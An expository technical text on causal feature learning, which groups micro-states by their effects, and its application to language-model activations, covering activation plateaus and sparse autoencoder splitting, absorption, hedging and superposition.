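The algorithm estimated how likely each recording was for each image, clustered the images and the recordings, and merged similar clusters. It recovered four kinds of image and four kinds of response (pulse, rhythm, both or neither), with probabilities close to the true ones. Clustering the recordings by appearance would have split each response in two, depending on whether the irrelevant neurons were in rhythm. The algorithm ignored that rhythm because no image made it more or less likely. However, all the data came from simulated experiments without confounding, so this test did not involve the theorem.

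A cause with four values can sometimes be broken into simpler ones. Suppose a researcher cares only about the pulse and groups the four responses by whether they contain one. Merging the images that now have the same effect leaves one distinction, whether an image has a horizontal bar. Chalupka and colleagues call this pair of variables, the horizontal bar and the pulse, subsidiary. The vertical bar and the pulse are not such a pair, because setting the vertical bar is an ambiguous manipulation for the pulse. An image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 if it also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't.

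Here the two bars and the two responses combine to reproduce the full table, which suggests two independent mechanisms. In almost all possible systems, the full cause and effect have no subsidiary variables, so finding them is informative. Searching for them takes a lot of computation because the algorithm tries every way of grouping the responses. Four responses can be grouped in 15 ways, and ten in 115,975.

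The best-known application uses real climate data. Chalupka, Perona, Eberhardt and a colleague applied the extended method to maps of east–west wind strength and sea surface temperature over the equatorial Pacific. El Niño is an unusual warming of part of the Pacific by more than 0.5°C. Chalupka reports that the resulting classes included westerly winds, which went with El Niño, and easterly winds, which went with its cold counterpart, La Niña. Eberhardt stresses in *Causal Macro Variables* that the method found El Niño from the data, without a definition from climate scientists.

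Nobody could carry out step 3, because that would require setting the winds over an ocean. The classes are therefore observational, and the causal claim is a hypothesis that agrees with climate science. The theorem also assumes that the effect doesn't influence the cause, but warm water in the Pacific changes the winds above it. The result shows that the method can find a macro-variable that scientists already use, but it is weaker evidence that the method can separate causes from correlations outside a simulation.

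### Approximate groups and continuous data

The exact definition is strict. If every micro-state has a slightly different effect, every state forms its own class and the method achieves nothing. One remedy is to trade detail against accuracy. A causal information bottleneck looks for a variable C that keeps few bits of information about the micro-state X while its setting still tells us as much as possible about the effect. In symbols, it minimises

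$$I(X; C) - \beta\, I(C \to T)$$

The first term counts the bits that C retains about X, and the second measures how much setting C reduces uncertainty about T. The constant β sets the penalty for losing causal information. If β is very large, only states with the same effect share a value, and C becomes coarser as β falls.

In version 1 of the cholesterol example, such a trade-off would most naturally merge low–low and high–high, the states with the closest effects (0.4 and 0.3), so it would not recover total cholesterol as a variable. The effect of setting the merged value would depend on the mixture of the two states, but it would stay between 0.3 and 0.4, whereas setting total cholesterol to medium could have an effect anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8.

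Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, address both approximate groups and continuous outcomes. For an outcome such as income, they divide the range into bins and group micro-states that give the same probability for every bin. The Causal Coarsening Theorem still applies, but the groups now depend on where the bins begin and end. If one bin runs from $10,000 to $20,000, the method can't detect the effect of a training programme that raises someone's income from $11,000 to $19,000.

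For approximate groups, there is always a partition in which any sizeable part of a group behaves much like the whole group. The proof guarantees this only on average. With a tolerance of 0.1, only parts that contain more than a tenth of the group have to match it, so one state in a hundred could behave very differently. The proof also covers only observed probabilities, so applying the result to interventions requires further assumptions or experiments.

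Huang and colleagues apply the method to data on voting and on the National Supported Work job-training programme. They report that it reliably reduces the number of states and detects differences in effect between the groups. They are partly motivated by the question of whether attributes such as race can be causes. Some theorists have proposed treating race as a macro-variable that summarises many finer features of a person. Huang and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether such a variable can preserve the effects of those features, since people with the same value may differ in ways that matter.

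Chalupka and colleagues' micro-states consist of characteristics such as age, education and income. These may be aggregates too, since two people with twelve years of schooling can have had very different educations. Causal feature learning can only merge the states that the data distinguish. If total cholesterol were the finest measurement available, clustering could not separate HDL from LDL. They leave open what happens when a measured micro-state already combines states with different effects.

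## Grouping activations by their downstream effects

Causal feature learning applies to any micro-states that someone can set, including the activations of a network. The effect is then some output Y that the researcher chooses. Two activation vectors h and h′ share a value if setting the layer to either gives the same distribution over Y:

$$P(Y \mid do(h)) = P(Y \mid do(h'))$$

A researcher with the weights can measure these effects directly instead of estimating them from observational data. But a transformer computes a separate vector for each token, and the effect of changing one vector can depend on the rest of the prompt. The researcher therefore has to fix the prompt or require the effects to match in several prompts.

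### Two units and four outputs

Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, each of which can take any real value. The classes depend on the output we choose:

| Output | Classes |
|---|---|
| Whether h₁ + h₂ > 1 | Two half-planes |
| Whether h₁ + h₂ > 1, and whether h₁ > 0.5 | Four regions |
| The value of h₁ + h₂ | One line for each sum |
| The values of h₁ + h₂ and h₁ | One point each |

The points (0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2) both have a sum of 1.1, so they share a class in the first and third rows. They are in different classes in the second row because only (0.9, 0.2) has h₁ above 0.5. In the last row, no two points share a class because the sum and h₁ together determine h₂.

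Geiger and colleagues' two-neuron network, which answers "true" when the sum exceeds 1.8, has the same form as the first row. Grouping its activations by the answer gives one class for "true" and one for "false", and loses the separate variables for the two inputs, which distributed alignment search can find in that layer. Once we set the layer, the rest of the network is a fixed function, so each class corresponds by definition to exactly one output distribution, and the macro-variable only relabels the output. Saying that a model refused because its activation was in the refusal class therefore doesn't explain why it refused. We can still learn from the partition where the classes lie in activation space, for example whether a flat boundary separates them.

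### Why the full output gives almost no grouping

A language model's output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Taking all these probabilities as the effect would avoid an arbitrary choice, but the classes would be almost as fine as the activations themselves. Qwen2-0.5B is one of the small language models that Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) study in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. Its activations have 896 coordinates and its vocabulary has 151,936 tokens. The last step rescales the final activation to a standard length, which we can write as n(h), and multiplies it by a matrix U with one row per token. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the resulting scores. So h and h′ give the same distribution if and only if

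$$U\big(n(h) - n(h')\big) = c\,\mathbf{1}$$

for some number c, where **1** is a vector of ones. That is 151,936 equations in 897 unknowns. Unless U has a very special form, the only solution is n(h) = n(h′), so two final activations share a class only if they point in the same direction and differ in length.

Grouping activations by their downstream effects merges little more at earlier layers. Each block adds to the residual stream, so two different vectors become identical only if the additions cancel their difference in every coordinate. The vectors with a given next-token distribution typically form no more than a curve in the 896-dimensional space, and different points on that curve would usually lead to different predictions for later tokens. Chalupka and colleagues allow for this in general, saying that macro-variables may be "barely coarser (if at all)" than the micro-variables.

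### Coarser effects and tolerances

One remedy is to choose a coarser effect, such as the most probable next token. At the final layer, each class contains all the vectors that give one token the highest score, and these vectors form a cone with flat sides. This limits the number of classes to the size of the vocabulary, but most changes in probability do not affect which class an activation belongs to. If the top token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the activation stays in its class, whereas a fall from 0.505 to 0.495 may move it to another.

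Grouping by a coarse effect can also put together activations that have different effects in other prompts. "One month after February" and "twelve months after March" both have the answer March, though the sums are 1 + 2 = 3 and 12 + 3 = 15. If the effect is the month that Llama-3.1-8B names, their activations belong in the same class. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that represents the result in calendar questions and copied it into ordinary addition prompts. The model then gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15. Its answer was the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Defining the effect by the model's answers to both kinds of prompt would therefore put the two activations in separate classes.

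Another remedy is to treat two activations as equivalent if their effects differ by less than some tolerance, but this relation isn't transitive, so it doesn't define classes. In the two-unit layer with the output h₁ + h₂ and a tolerance of 0.1, a sum of 1.00 matches 1.08, and 1.08 matches 1.16, but 1.00 does not match 1.16. Merging all activations linked by a chain of matches puts the whole plane in one class. The same happens in any network whose output changes continuously with the activation, because small enough steps can connect any two vectors. Cutting the range into bins does give classes, but, as with income, they depend on where the bins begin and end.

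Chalupka and colleagues' implementation merges clusters whose effects are close in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. They add that when few clusters remain, the best solution in practice is to merge them by hand. Nobody could do that for every region of a language model's activation space, and a single tolerance for differences in effect may not suit the whole space either. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured how strongly language models respond to changes in different directions. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost immediately. By one measure, the strongest direction had about 70 times the effect of the weakest. They therefore set a separate threshold for each pair of directions.

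The causal information bottleneck avoids the problem of transitivity because it chooses the whole assignment of states to values at once instead of comparing pairs. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) tested it on a small system in which two binary causes affect an outcome only through their sum, and another variable confounds one of the causes with the outcome. When it had to keep all the causal information, the method found the three possible sums in 98% of runs.

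However, merging states with different effects brings back ambiguous manipulation, so we must choose how often each state occurs when we set the merged value. Simoes and colleagues first weight all states equally, then account for which value each state belongs to. This works for a short list of states, but an unbounded continuous space has no uniform distribution. Their experiments use only small discrete systems, and they leave continuous variables to future work.

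### Plateaus around real activations

A third remedy is to group only the activations that real inputs produce. This restriction alone doesn't merge any activations, since different prompts nearly always produce different ones, and it excludes many of the vectors that interventions create. The restriction would help if real activations formed clusters, with similar effects within each cluster and gaps between clusters too wide for a chain of small steps to cross.

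Some experiments suggest this. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, took real activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small and rotated them in random directions. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. Randomly generated vectors did not show the same pattern. Heimersheim acknowledged that the result might show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations.

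Janiak and colleagues moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation, A, to another's, B, and measured how far the final activation F had moved from its starting point:

$$d(\alpha) = \big\lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \big\rVert, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word, the curve was flat at first, jumped sharply and then became flat again. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first pair lies in two stable regions and the second pair probably in one. But they plotted d(α) as a fraction of d(1), so the straight line shows that there was no jump but doesn't show that the two outputs were nearly the same.

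The jumps were absent in untrained networks and became sharper with training and model size. In larger Qwen2 models, though, similar and dissimilar prompts behaved more alike. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, grouping by effect would merge fewer activations as models improve. Janiak and colleagues saw comparable results in several other model families, but not in Google's Gemma.

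Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundaries sharper. Holding the outputs of the attention blocks constant along the path changed the curves little, but doing the same for the MLP blocks, which contain the non-linear neurons, removed the plateaus completely. Groups formed with a tolerance should therefore be clearer at an early layer, where many later blocks can reduce the differences within each group.

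Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, measured how much a few layers stretch or compress the space around activations. They drew a circle through two real activations, passed points on it through the layers and recorded how fast the output changed along the circle. The output changed slowly near each activation and quickly between them, so a barrier separated two basins. Synthetic activations with similar statistics generally shared one basin. A random real pair had a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair 94% to almost 100% of the time, depending on the model.

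This is some support for restricting the method to real activations. But barriers between randomly chosen pairs could mean that the basins are very small, in which case they would group few activations together. The number of basins also depends on the path. Along directions that separate English, Chinese and Greek text, Finlayson and colleagues found just three basins in Llama 3.1 8B, one per language, and the English basin was much the largest. Activations in the English and Chinese basins led the model to continue in English and Chinese respectively. The basins therefore correspond well to classes for the coarse effect "language of the next token".

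They used this result to improve steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to an activation to change the output. To make the model switch from English to Chinese, they chose the vector's size separately for each activation, so that the sum landed in the middle of the Chinese basin. On web text, the most probable next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, versus 74.8% with the best fixed size. The gain is modest, and they describe the work as largely exploratory.

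The shape of a plateau may also give a reason to prefer some directions to others, which the symmetry of the residual stream does not. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations towards pairs of directions, such as one for wealth and one for gender, and towards mixtures of the two. Suppose the output passes the threshold at an angle α₁ for the first direction and α₂ for the second. For a mixture at an angle φ between them, they fitted the angle α by

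$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^{p} = 1$$

With p = 2 the boundary is an ellipse, and neither direction is special. With p above 2, an activation has to move further towards a mixture than towards a pure direction before the output changes. The wealth and gender pair gave p = 2.40 in Gemma-2-9B. If α₁ = α₂, the sine of the angle for an even mixture is then

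$$\sin\alpha = 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}\,\sin\alpha_1 \approx 1.06\,\sin\alpha_1$$

or about 6% larger. The average for such directions was about 2.3 across six models, compared with about 2 for random directions. Dictionary directions from a sparse autoencoder gave values above 2 but closer to it. The difference is small, but it comes from the network's response to interventions and not from the distribution of its activations.

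### Belief states

A variable can simplify a layer even if it has infinitely many values, provided it has few dimensions. Belief states are an example. Suppose a process with a few hidden states produces a sequence of tokens. An observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state and update the probabilities after every token. This list of probabilities is the belief state. Two histories that lead to the same belief state have the same distribution over future tokens. The theory of computational mechanics groups histories by their futures in this way, and Chalupka and colleagues trace their method back to it.

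Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers on sequences of this kind. For one process, the belief states form a fractal pattern in a plane. A linear projection of the final residual stream onto two dimensions, which keeps only two numbers per activation, closely reproduced that pattern. Grouping the activations into a few classes would have destroyed it.

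Belief states can make finer distinctions than predicting the next token requires. Suppose every sequence is either A, C, A or B, C, B. The second token is always C, so grouping first tokens by next-token probabilities puts A and B together. Grouping them by the whole future separates them, because the third token differs. For a transformer, the choice between these two effects determines whether the variable includes differences that affect only later tokens.

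Like any accurate probe, the projection leaves open whether all activations with the same reading have the same effect.

### Training variables on effects instead of reconstruction

Most sparse autoencoders learn their variables by reconstructing the activation, which can favour quantities that don't affect the output. In the earlier example of a two-unit layer, the output depends only on the sum h₁ + h₂. If the difference h₁ − h₂ is independent of the sum and has nine times its variance across the data, a linear autoencoder that can keep only one number will keep the difference. This preserves 90% of the variance but loses all information about the output, whereas grouping activations by their effects keeps the sum.

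Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) made an early attempt to combine the two aims in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They inserted autoencoders at several layers of networks that classify photographs of birds and pedestrians. The training loss included a "shallow" term, the error in the reconstructed activation, and a "deep" term, the KL divergence between the network's outputs with and without the autoencoder. They gave the deep term far more weight, so the decoder could alter an activation as long as the classification stayed the same. Another term favoured sparse, smooth feature images that people could interpret.

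Harradon and colleagues then set feature images to zero at random, recorded the consequences and fitted a causal model to the results. In a pedestrian classifier, a feature that followed a person's outline had an average effect of about 0.097 on the classification probability. A feature that picked out feet had an effect of only 0.0007, although reconstructing the activation might well require it.

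The deep term ensures that the code contains enough information to recover the output, but it doesn't require activations with the same effect to share a code. Their causal model also reduced each feature image to its average and then to two values, so "high" may cover images with different effects. And because the deep term compares outputs only for activations from the data, it doesn't determine what happens when someone combines features in new ways. This matters because activations built from features can behave differently from real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) later found that activations built from the dictionary elements of sparse autoencoders lack the plateaus that surround real activations.

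Recent work trains variables directly on downstream effects, but doesn't derive classes of activations that have the same effect. In distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues used in 2026, researchers supply the variable and training only locates it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested directions from MELBO, a method that searches without labels for the direction that changes a later layer most. Moving along such a direction leads quickly out of a plateau, but it doesn't show which other activations have the same effect as the starting point.

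No published study appears to have applied the full procedure of causal feature learning to a language model. Each test would need only one run of the later layers. But activations grouped together for one prompt may have different effects in another, as with the sums 3 and 15, so the researcher would have to repeat the tests across many prompts.

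## Logical overlap between sparse autoencoder features

Training a sparse autoencoder for accurate reconstruction and few active latents doesn't make the latents logically independent. For example, a dictionary can contain one latent for animals and another for dogs. Independent fixability then fails, because every dog is an animal.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several in a larger one. A latent for punctuation marks, for example, may split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the larger dictionary may then have no latent for punctuation in general, even if the network uses that category.

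In absorption, the general latent remains but does not activate where a more specific latent is active. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responded to female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

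Both changes reduce the number of active latents. Suppose an activation contains a direction a if a word names an animal, and also a perpendicular direction d if the animal is a dog. Out of 100 words, 20 name animals and 5 of those name dogs. With one latent for each direction, each dog word activates two latents and each other animal word activates one, for a total of 25. But if the dog latent's direction includes both a and d, that latent can reconstruct the activation for a dog by itself. The animal latent can then be inactive for dogs, which lowers the total to 20 with no loss of accuracy. Splitting can give a larger reduction. If every species had its own latent, keeping the general animal latent would give a total of 40, and dropping it would give 20.

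Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that partial absorption also pays. Let δ be the share of the animal direction that the dog latent takes over, from 0 to 1. For a dog, the animal latent has the value 1 − δ, and the reconstruction is exact whatever δ is:

$$(1-\delta)\,a + (d + \delta a) = a + d$$

The expected sum of the two latents' values is

$$p_{\text{dog}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{other}}$$

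where the two probabilities are those of a dog and of any other animal. This sum falls as δ rises, so a penalty on it favours complete absorption. The proof lets the dog latent's direction get longer as it takes in more of a. If training fixes the length at one, the latent's value has to rise instead, but the sum for a dog still falls from 2 to about 1.41.

Some sparse autoencoders have no such penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest values. Absorption helps here too, because each inactive latent allows another to be active in its place. Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in a simulation of this design. In a simpler simulation with four perpendicular features, training recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature was inactive whenever the more specific feature was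 present.

### From entailment to exclusion

Consider single words, and treat each latent as either on (1) or off (0):

| Word | Animal latent, no absorption | Animal latent, after absorption | Dog latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A general latent for "animal" and a latent for "dog", each on or off, have four combinations of values, but only three are possible, whether or not absorption occurs. Without absorption, "animal = 0, dog = 1" is impossible because being a dog entails being an animal. After absorption, the general latent means "animal but not dog", so the two latents are mutually exclusive. Independent fixability therefore fails in both cases. After absorption, setting the general latent's property to 0 is also ambiguous, because both tables and dogs have that value.

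Exclusive alternatives belong in one variable with several values, here "no animal", "dog" and "another animal". The choice of variables affects which causal claims we make. Suppose a model suggests calling a vet whenever a text is about a sick animal of any species, and this text is about a dog. If "dog" and "another animal" are separate variables, we would usually test the effect of "dog" by changing it from 1 to 0 while holding "another animal" at 0. The text is then about no animal, so the suggestion disappears and we count being about a dog as a cause of it. With a single variable, we can see that the suggestion remains when we change "dog" to "another animal" and disappears only when we change it to "no animal".

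Splitting also produces mutually exclusive latents. In one dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words that start with a lower-case l and another for words that start with a capital L. They don't regard this as a problem for interpretation, because both latents are easy to identify. For causal analysis, though, the two latents should be values of one variable, since no word starts with both letters.

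Absorption may also be partial. In another of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, the strength of the general feature varied. When both features had strength 1, the specific latent's value was 1.27 and the general latent's was 0.22. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the general latent switched off. The general latent was therefore supplying only the part of the general feature's strength that the specific latent didn't. Partial absorption doesn't require strict entailment. In a simulation where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's value still fell to 0.67 when both features were present.

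### The first-letter test

In 2024, Chanin and colleagues tested real dictionaries on a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then looked for matching latents in published dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No dictionary's latents classified the words as well as the probes did.

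One latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no missed cases. It did not activate on the word "short", although the probe and the model both identified the first letter correctly. A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for S far more than zeroing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the S direction from the latent.

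The model was therefore using the first letter of "short". A researcher who tested this by setting the main S latent to zero would see no change, because the latent was already at zero, and could wrongly conclude that the letter didn't matter.

Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is as a fraction of the words that the probe correctly classified as starting with a given letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if all the letter's main latents were inactive and one other latent, whose direction partly matched the probe's, had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including some they had trained on small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in dictionaries with more latents or fewer active latents.

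The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by later layers the model has already copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer. Spelling has clear right answers, but it is a narrow subject and may not be typical of the concepts researchers want to study.

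### Setting latents to any values

One reply is that a researcher can still set the dog latent to 1 and the animal latent to 0, whatever the text is about. In this reply, a feature is a part of the network, whereas in the objection it is a property of the input. Chanin and colleagues distinguish the two by calling the concept a "feature" and the dictionary element a "latent".

The reply is correct for latents, although an edit to one may change the reading of another if their directions overlap. But the result of each combination depends on the dictionary. In the dog example, allowing the dog latent's direction to be longer than one, the activations are:

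| Animal latent | Dog latent | Activation, no absorption | Activation, with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | a | a |
| 0 | 1 | d | a + d |
| 1 | 1 | a + d | 2a + d |

The activation for a real dog is a + d. Setting "animal = 0, dog = 1" produces this activation with absorption, but without absorption it produces d alone, which no word in the example produces. A researcher who describes either edit as removing the animal and keeping the dog is again talking about properties of the input, and no input fits that description.

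The labels can also make an edit less effective than a researcher expects. Chanin and colleagues tried to change which letter Gemma-2-2B named by setting the true letter's latent to zero and another letter's latent to its usual value. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the edit changed the answer completely for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because the true letter's latent may already have been at zero.

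### Dictionary size and canonical units

Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller ones). They tested whether dictionaries are complete and atomic.

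To test whether a smaller dictionary is complete, they added latents to it from larger dictionaries, a procedure they call stitching. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the combined one counts it twice. In that case, they can replace the old latents with the new ones.

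Leask and colleagues used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma-2-2B. There were too many combinations to test, so they sorted the latents by similarity of direction. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, but many latents in the larger ones were versions of latents already in the smaller ones.

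To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including ones for scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E. For 1,000 latents, they gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original latent from five options. The language model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

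The result suggests that many latents are combinations, but it doesn't identify their indivisible parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It also relies on sparsity, so its own latents may be combinations. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't find canonical units.

Sparsity can also merge properties that have no logical connection. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and two would be active for a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and only one would be active for a blue square. If every input shows a single coloured shape, neither dictionary satisfies independent fixability. Six on–off latents have 64 combinations of values and nine have 512,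 but only nine combinations occur in each case. If colour and shape are instead two variables with three values each, they have nine combinations, and all of them can occur.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes for each task. A causal claim about a latent should therefore specify the dictionary, because a latent labelled "animal" may activate on dogs in a small dictionary but not in a larger one.

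### Hedging in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes what Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call hedging. If the dictionary has too few latents for two correlated features, one latent can reduce the reconstruction error by mixing them. In one of their examples, 30% of activations are a alone, 10% are a + d, and the rest are zero. A single latent with direction a fails to reconstruct d in 10% of cases, so the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the direction about 17 degrees towards d lowers the error to about 0.07, but the latent then represents neither feature exactly.

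Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from sparsity. Hedging requires only that two features be correlated, not that one entail the other. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. A sparsity penalty can prevent hedging when the correlation is positive and weak, but not when one feature entails the other or the correlation is negative.

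A hedged latent is a mixture of variables, like C = 2P₁ + P₂ in the two-particle example. Increasing a hedged animal latent also adds a little of the dog direction, even if the text is about a cat.

To measure hedging, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones represent, they should lose those parts. The measure is how far the old directions move along the new ones, minus their movement along random directions. They tested dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but it never reached zero at any size. In one case, they added a single latent, which responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most was one for the "rel" attribute used in those links.

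No dictionary size avoids both problems, since larger dictionaries have more absorption and smaller ones have more hedging.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian dolls, trains dictionaries of several sizes inside one another. The first m latents must rebuild the activation without help from the rest, for each of several values of m. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

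$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The smallest dictionary may have a latent for "animal" but none for "dog". If its animal latent did not fire on dogs, that dictionary would reconstruct their activations poorly, so absorption no longer lowers the training loss.

Bussmann and colleagues trained such dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes. With about 40 latents active per token, the absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. There was also less splitting, with each letter needing one latent on average instead of three. However, the reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

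*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs, using a version of the test that also counts partial absorption. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every design, but only slightly in the Matryoshka one. The Matryoshka design did best on most measures with 40 to 200 active latents, but often had no advantage above 200. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, it also lacked its usual advantage at removing unwanted correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent the tested concepts too weakly for a fair comparison.

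The inner dictionaries are also prone to hedging because they are small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso noticed that hedging adds some of the specific feature to what the general latent responds to, while absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. They gave the inner dictionaries less weight in training. In a simulation with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. In Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores over both the standard and the Matryoshka designs while keeping absorption low. They don't expect one set of weights to cancel both effects for every latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across separate training runs.

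Researchers were still developing the dictionaries and the tests in 2026. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes another hierarchical dictionary and measures absorption and splitting with the first-letter task. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts in GPT-2, which addresses the concern that spelling is too narrow a subject.

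Even a perfect hierarchical dictionary would not satisfy independent fixability for properties of the input. Its animal latent would be active for every animal, including dogs, so "animal = 0, dog = 1" would again be impossible. The latent would match its label, which helps interpretation, but a researcher building a causal model would still have to choose one level of the hierarchy and combine the mutually exclusive latents at that level into a single variable.

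## Whether feature values can be set independently

Logically unrelated features can still fail to be independently fixable, because a layer may have too few dimensions for every combination of their values. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reversing a point's position along the x, y or z axis. Each reversal can happen without the others, but if a network represents all three in a plane, changing one also changes the value read for another.

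### More directions than dimensions

Suppose a layer with n dimensions represents M features, each by a direction dᵢ of length one. If feature i has the value zᵢ, the activation is

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i d_i$$

When M is greater than n, the directions are linearly dependent, so there are numbers uᵢ, not all zero, for which Σuᵢdᵢ = 0. Adding any multiple of these numbers to the corresponding values leaves h unchanged. Later layers receive only h, so two lists of values that give the same h have the same effect on every output. One of the GPT-2 Small dictionaries that Leask and colleagues studied has 49,152 directions in 768 dimensions. If latents could also be negative, the lists that give any one activation would fill a space of at least 48,384 dimensions.

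The readings can't all vary freely either. Suppose a researcher reads feature i as bᵢ·h, where bᵢ is a probe vector. If the columns of D are the feature directions and the columns of B are the probe vectors, the readings are BᵀDz. For every reading to equal its feature's value, BᵀD would have to be the identity matrix, which has rank M. But D has only n rows, so BᵀD has rank at most n. The researcher can therefore set at most n readings independently, and n independent readings determine the rest. P₁, P₂ and C in the two-particle example can't be fixed independently for the same reason.

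Three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, are enough to see the problem. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), and use the same three directions as probes:

| Feature values | Activation | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The directions add up to zero, so turning on all three features gives the same activation as turning on none. Setting the first two features to 1 gives readings of only 0.5, because each feature lowers the other's reading by 0.5. Doubling both values raises these readings to 1 but lowers the third to −2, because the three readings always add up to zero.

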